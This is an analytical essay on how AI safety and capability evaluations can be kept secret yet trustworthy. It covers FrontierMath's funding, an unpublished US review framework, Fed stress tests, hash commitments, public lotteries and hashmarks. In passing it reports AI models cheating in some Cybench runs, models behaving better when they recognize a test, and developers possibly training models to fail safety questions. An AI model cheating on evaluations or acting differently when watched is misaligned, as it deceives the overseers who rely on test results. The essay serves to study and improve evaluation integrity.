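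CAISI suggests that evaluators with a private test share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. Each transcript reveals its question, so the evaluator has to stop using those tasks. A small subset is also likely to miss rare problems. If models cheated successfully in 0.3% of runs, the minimum that NIST reports for Cybench, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have only a 26% chance of including one of those runs, so the evaluator still has to search the rest itself.

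Evaluators can also publish results for each question without publishing the questions. Truong and colleagues do this for Humanity's Last Exam in a table of 19 AI systems and 1,792 questions that identifies each question by number instead of its text. Outsiders can then calculate how strongly two models' results correlate and find questions that weak models pass and strong ones fail. But they could not have found the mistake in the pyramid question this way, since there was no sign of it even in 830,000 answers. Detailed results can also help a developer game the test, because a developer who kept copies of the prompts could match them to the results and learn which answers the evaluator marked as unsafe.

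Publishing items after their last use is closest to what New York required. Outsiders can then check every question and answer, and anyone can repeat the old test. The evaluator can also correct its published scores, as the College Board did in 1982. The correction will come too late for some decisions, because a developer cannot take back published model weights the way a college can reconsider an application. An evaluator who expects to rely on a test for an irreversible decision should therefore pay for an independent review of the items before using them.

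An evaluator needs linking items to compare this year's models with last year's, and cannot publish them while they are in use. A mistake in one could therefore affect comparisons for years before outsiders see it. The evaluator could replace a few linking items at a time and publish the old ones, so that each year's test still shares most of its linking items with the one before.

Publishing retired items may also help later models recognize tests. An evaluator who releases hundreds of old sabotage scenarios gives developers material to train on and may show models what its scenarios look like. This matters less for tests of ability, such as questions about physics or software.

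### Questions that remain dangerous

Some test items, such as detailed questions and answers about how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, should stay secret even if publishing them would not help anyone game the test. An ordinary question is safe to publish once the evaluator has retired it, but correct instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain dangerous. A software flaw becomes less useful to attackers once people install a fix, and a jailbreak may stop working once the developer changes the model. But some people never update their software, and developers cannot update every copy of a model whose weights are public.

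For these tests, the AAIMES Network recommends publishing how the evaluator created and checked the dataset, along with a general description of its contents and possibly some synthetic examples. For instance, an evaluator could publish a question about a harmless bacterium that tests the same laboratory skills as a secret question about a dangerous one. Outsiders could then judge whether the format is clear and the scoring fair, but not whether the answer key for the secret question is correct.

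The tests with the strongest case for secrecy may therefore also need outside review the most. Between 18% and 30% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam were doubtful, and a wrong answer in a test about pathogens could make a dangerous model look safe. The network allows evaluators to share sensitive material with vetted recipients who need it, such as other governments' institutes. One institute could answer another's questions without seeing the official answers, and both could then examine every question where their answers differ. Given how often the physics students disagreed, the institutes would also need a third expert to settle disputes.

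## Whether outsiders can trust a secret test

A second institute can check the answers to a secret test, but most people who rely on the result will never see the questions. They may have three worries about the evaluator, each of which needs a different remedy. The evaluator may be biased for or against a developer. It may have let one developer see the test and not the others. It may also fail a developer that had no way to know the rules and has nobody to appeal to.

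### Evaluators with something to gain

People trust some secret tests, including NIST's face recognition test. Truong and colleagues attribute its good reputation to the fact that NIST has no commercial stake in the results. NIST also publishes its protocols, accepts software from any company, and has reported on uncomfortable subjects such as demographic bias.

They have more doubts about Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL and sells training data to AI developers. A developer who buys this data could do better on SEAL without anyone cheating, because the tasks in the data may resemble those in the test. Outsiders cannot measure the resemblance without seeing the questions. Wohnig and colleagues add that a private benchmark lets one organization decide who can take the test, when to change the questions and how to score the answers.

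A government institute has nothing to sell, but it may face political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the government's AI testing center to report informally to one of its offices. The center, now called CAISSI, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Informal reporting does not show that anyone has changed a test result, but a company that has quarreled with the administration, as Anthropic has, would find it hard to rule this out without seeing how the center reached its conclusions.

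### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The best-known case of a developer having privileged access to a secret test involves FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and kept almost all the problems unpublished. It asked the mathematicians who wrote them to sign non-disclosure agreements and not to discuss the problems by email. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. A new version of the paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

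The following month, an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and the solutions, apart from a planned set of 50, and Epoch AI could not share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

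The contract also barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work, but Epoch AI told only some of them. In a reply to the *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* post, a member of Epoch AI's staff called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

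Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it had an advantage over its competitors. A developer that has a test can run it on many experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. It could do this far less often if it had to ask Epoch AI for each result.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the reported score was accurate but told readers that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems held back from OpenAI. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This does not show that the first score was false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and an earlier selection of the problems.

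The 50 held-back problems were a weaker safeguard than they first appeared, because Epoch AI would still give OpenAI the text and withhold only the solutions. A company with the text could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, which might take a few months of expert work in total. The economist Paul Romer objected to this arrangement in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance.

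Fifty problems are also too few to detect anything except a large advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on 250 familiar problems and 50 held-back ones has a standard error of 6.7 points, so a ten-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

The arrangement still exists, though Epoch AI now discloses it prominently. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. It also describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

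For a later benchmark, Epoch AI chose problems that no mathematician has solved, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* publishes the problems and names the funder, Schmidt Sciences, in its first line. Epoch AI keeps the programs that check solutions private and charges for access, but promises everyone the same terms. Safety evaluators can rarely copy this design, because few dangerous tasks have unknown answers that a program can check.

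### The US government's unpublished framework

Epoch AI kept its problems and its contract secret, but anyone could read how the test worked. The US government has kept even the rules of its testing program secret. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, then design a framework under which developers can volunteer unreleased models for review.

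Secrecy is easy to defend for the classified benchmark, because detailed hacking tasks could help attackers, but harder to defend for the framework, which contains rules rather than test questions. The White House completed the framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

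The companies that could prepare for the review know the rules, while researchers, allied governments and companies outside the process do not. An evaluator worried about gaming would do the opposite. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists basic facts that outsiders still could not find out in October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

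Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records in August and sued for them on September 1. On its behalf, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get early access, without outside oversight. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

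The government then refused to release the most important documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that it had done so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's letter of October 30, which lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

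| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order discussing legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" with early access to a model | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

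The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for some of the material: if the framework contains capability thresholds, a foreign government might learn from them what American officials consider dangerous. But the government also said it could not separate out a single passage for release. Disclosing which kinds of models the framework covers, how long a review takes and who decides seems unlikely to help an attacker.

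Outsiders have more reason to worry because the reviews can have consequences. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

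Calling the framework voluntary can also make decisions under it harder to appeal. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that Congress had not authorized. But a company that "agrees" to delay a release may have no formal decision to challenge. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Neither safeguard would require the government to publish its classified benchmark.

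### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

American bank regulators have dealt with similar complaints for years. The Federal Reserve runs an annual stress test that estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession. The result helps determine how much capital a bank must have, meaning money from its owners that can absorb losses. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, a difference of half a percentage point in the requirement amounts to $5 billion.

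The Fed publishes the imaginary recession each year, including figures for unemployment and house prices. It applies them to each bank's holdings on an earlier date, so a bank cannot improve its result by selling its riskiest loans after reading the scenario. But for years the Fed did not publish the full models that turn the scenario into estimated losses. In an AI evaluation, the scenario would correspond to the test question and the models to the scoring program.

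In a 2019 policy statement, the Fed explained that banks with the full models could change their holdings to get a better result without becoming safer. Many banks might also buy the assets whose risk the models underestimated, so one modeling mistake could weaken the whole financial system. And banks might copy the Fed's models and stop developing their own ways to measure risk. The Fed did agree to publish more detailed descriptions of its models, along with the losses they predicted for invented loan portfolios.

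Secrecy has a cost even if it prevents all of this. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show that a bank may avoid useful investments because it is afraid of failing. In an invented example, a bank gains 1 if it makes a new kind of loan and passes the test, but loses 4 if the loan makes it fail. If it thinks the secret model has a 30% chance of failing it, its expected gain is

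0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

The bank therefore won't make the loan, although the regulator would probably have approved it. The regulator can make the test easier, so that the bank expects only a 10% chance of failure. The expected gain is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the bank lends. But an easier test also lets some bad loans through. Leitner and Williams find that revealing part of the model can be better, for example if shortages of capital don't do much harm to society.

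The same fear could affect AI developers. A company that doesn't know which answers would fail a secret biology test might train its model to refuse ordinary medical questions too. If missing a danger would cause moderate harm, the evaluator should probably explain more about which answers fail. The case for secrecy is stronger if a miss could be catastrophic and an explanation would help developers game the test.

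### The banks' lawsuit and its result

On December 24, 2024, banking and business associations sued the Fed in Ohio. They argued that its stress test models and scenarios in effect set binding rules for banks, so the law required the Fed to publish them and consider public comments first. The Fed had announced a day earlier that it planned to make the tests more transparent, citing changes in administrative law.

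In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing its full models and inviting comments on important changes to them and on each year's scenario. Governor Michael Barr, who had previously led bank supervision, had warned that full disclosure would help banks game the test, and he voted against the proposal. In February 2026, the Fed decided to keep banks' existing stress-test requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. The 2026 test would therefore not change how much capital any bank needed.

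It is therefore too early to know how banks will respond to open models when the results matter. Legal pressure clearly contributed to the change, and nobody had shown that gaming was no longer a danger. An AI regulator that can block releases may face the same legal pressure, regardless of the research on gaming.

Banks could already appeal individual results while the models were secret. In August 2024, the Fed reduced Goldman Sachs' buffer, the extra capital that the stress test requires, from 6.4% to 6.2% after the bank supplied more information about past expenses. AI evaluators could offer similar appeals. A developer that ran the test on its own servers has already received the questions, so an appeal would reveal little more than the answer key and the scoring rule. The evaluator could retire the disputed questions afterward.

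The parallel is weaker for test questions than for appeals. An AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test, whereas a bank's loans don't perform better because the Fed is examining them. An AI evaluator also has to show the model every question, while the Fed can use its models without sending them to the banks. Training an AI model on published answers is much cheaper than exploiting a published Fed model, since a bank has to spend time and money buying and selling assets to do that. Even if publishing the Fed's models turns out well, that would not show that AI evaluators can safely publish their questions.

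Regulators can also check the Fed's models against losses in real recessions. AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes, so outsiders would have trouble judging a scoring rule for catastrophic risks even if they could read it.

### Fixing a test before anyone takes it

An evaluator can prove some things about a secret test without revealing its questions. For example, the evaluator can make a cryptographic commitment by calculating a short code, called a hash, from each test item and publishing the codes before testing. Nobody can work backward from a code to the item. If the evaluator later shows someone the item, that person can recalculate the code and confirm that it matches the published one.

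Suppose an evaluator has written ten scenarios, numbered 0 to 9, and will use three of them. It adds a long, secret random string to each scenario before calculating the code. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the text of a scenario could confirm the guess by calculating its code. The evaluator also includes the scoring instructions with each scenario, so that it can't change what counts as a pass while keeping the scenario the same.

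| Date | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The evaluator publishes ten codes, the pass mark and the rule for the draw | Changing a scenario or the pass mark later |
| March 3 | The developer publishes a code for its model's weights | Replacing the model after the draw |
| March 8 | A national lottery draws balls 17, 42 and 35, and their last digits select scenarios 7, 2 and 5 | Choosing scenarios to help or hurt the developer |
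| March 10 | The model passes scenarios 7 and 2 but fails 5 | |
| April 2 | An auditor checks scenario 5 against its code | Hiding a change from the developer |

The lottery in this example has balls numbered 1 to 60, so each last digit is equally likely. If two balls had the same last digit, the evaluator would use the next ball.

Suppose the developer suspects that the evaluator rewrote scenario 5 to make the model fail. The evaluator gives an independent auditor the scenario, its scoring instructions and its random string. The auditor calculates the code and confirms that it matches the one published on March 1. The developer learns that the scenario has not changed since then, and the other seven remain secret.

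A real evaluator could do the same with thousands of items. Wohnig and colleagues build this into PeerBench, a proposed public testing system in which test writers publish hashes of their questions and answers in advance. The system later reveals a random selection for others to check. If an evaluator secretly replaced 50 of its 1,000 items after publishing the hashes, and then had to reveal 50 items chosen at random, there would be a 93% chance that at least one was a replacement.

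Commitments make honest corrections slightly harder. An evaluator that finds a wrong answer after publishing its codes should not fix it quietly, because the item would then look tampered with. It can instead publish a new code with a dated explanation and have the auditor confirm that the correction was justified. A benchmark with as many errors as FrontierMath would need many of these notices.

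### Drawing items in public

The evaluator should not make the random draw in private. Suppose it has already run a model on a large pool of items and must report a score for 100 of them. It could try 20 random draws and report the highest score. With a standard error of 3 points, as in the earlier example of a model that passes 90% of items, this would raise the score by 5 to 6 points on average, and every item in the chosen draw would still match its published code.

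A public source of randomness prevents this as long as the evaluator names the source, and the exact rule for using it, before anyone can know the outcome. The source could be a lottery or the NIST randomness beacon, an online service that publishes a new random number every minute. A testing center in the Commerce Department should not rely on the beacon alone, because NIST belongs to the same department. It could combine the beacon's number with a lottery result from another country. The draw would then be fair unless someone controlled or predicted both.

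Brazil has used public draws to protect audits from suspicions of political bias. In 2003, the federal government began using lotteries to choose which municipalities it would audit for corruption. It held the draws at the state bank that runs the national lottery and invited journalists and party representatives, so an opposition mayor had little reason to claim that the president had chosen the town. Auditors then spent days examining how each chosen municipality had spent federal money, and the government published their findings.

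Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, estimated that a past audit also reduced later corruption by about 8%. An AI institute with too few staff to test every release could use the same kind of public lottery to choose which developers to test. However, the lottery would not show that its staff then treated every developer equally, just as the Brazilian lottery could not show this about the auditors.

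### An auditor who sees everything

Codes and lotteries do not show outsiders who has seen the items, who paid for them, or whether the evaluator ran the test several times and reported only one result. In the FrontierMath case, a commitment could have shown that nobody changed the problems after November 2024, but not that OpenAI had them.

An independent auditor could have discovered this by reading the contract. For a secret safety test, the auditor would need access to the items, the scoring program, the full results, the list of people who have seen the test, and any agreements with developers or funders. The auditor would then publish an opinion without revealing the items. The auditor might state that the evaluator used every item that the lottery selected, reported every completed run, and gave no developer early access.

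An auditor that depends on the evaluator for its income has a reason to overlook problems. A government or a group of developers with competing interests could pay the auditor instead, or the evaluator could pick one by public draw from a list of approved auditors. The evaluator can limit leaks by having the auditor work on the evaluator's computers and by showing most of the auditor's staff only a sample of the test items.

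The auditor can also hear appeals if the evaluator has agreed in advance to accept the auditor's decisions. An auditor who can only report that a scoring rule was wrong gives a developer much less protection than one who can order a new score.

### Public questions with hidden answers

Another method lets outsiders check a model's score themselves. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions in full but only the hashes of the correct answers. Anyone can ask a model a question, hash its answer and check whether the hash matches the published one. Researchers could use this to test for knowledge about biological weapons, for example, without publishing a guide to the subject.

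The method also includes a check on the answer key. Several experts write questions and then answer one another's, sending only hashes of their answers to the organizer. The organizer discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree. This can remove many faulty questions without the organizer learning the answers. A faulty question can still pass if the experts share a mistaken belief, because their hashes would match.

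Each answer must have exactly one correct form, because changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. The name of a chemical could work, but an explanation of how to make it could not. Most tests of behavior are unsuitable for the same reason.

The more serious weakness is that an attacker can guess the answers. If the answer is yes or no, an attacker can hash both words and see which one matches. The secret random strings in the example with ten scenarios prevent this, but a hashmark cannot use them because everyone must be able to check an answer. Bricman instead combines each answer with its question before hashing. This stops an attacker from reusing one list of hashes for every question, but the attacker can still guess answers one question at a time.

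Bricman's other defense is to use a deliberately slow method of hashing. In his example, an ordinary processor core needs about a minute for each guess. The protection depends on how many answers are plausible:

| Number of plausible answers | Time to try them all on one core | Time on 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1 minute |
| 1 million | 1.9 years | 17 hours |

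An attacker can guess much faster by using a language model to list the most likely answers first. If the correct answer is among the model's first 100 guesses, the attacker can find it in less than two hours on one core. Bricman acknowledges this problem but replies that the aim is to make guessing harder than other ways of obtaining the information, and that a model whose guesses are this good already has some of the knowledge. But the attacker still learns from the hash which of the 100 guesses is right. The protection also gets weaker as models improve.

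A hashmark shows developers the questions, so a company could still train its model to fail them. The method is better at keeping dangerous answers from the public than at preventing gaming. Researchers could use a hashmark to compare models when developers have no reason to hide the models' abilities, and evaluators could keep other questions secret for release decisions.

### A fair draw from an unfair pool

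None of these techniques can show that a test measures the right thing. An evaluator could commit to 1,000 trivia questions, draw 100 by lottery and have an auditor confirm every step, but the result would not show whether a model would help with a cyberattack. The auditor might notice the problem, but only if its job includes judging the test's design as well as the evaluator's conduct.

They also can't show that the evaluator chose the pool fairly. Suppose model A fails 20% of scenarios about sabotage and 5% of those about deception, while model B fails 5% and 20%. If four fifths of the pool concerns sabotage and the rest deception, A will fail about 17% of the test and B about 8%. If four fifths concerns deception, A will fail about 8% and B about 17%. An evaluator who knew these rates could choose a mix that made either model look safer before publishing any codes, and the scenarios drawn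 by lottery would have roughly the same mix.

A pool can also be unintentionally unfair. Wohnig and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that certain leading models had failed, which put those models at a disadvantage against any new model, even one of equal ability. Such a comparison would be misleading even if every question matched its published code.
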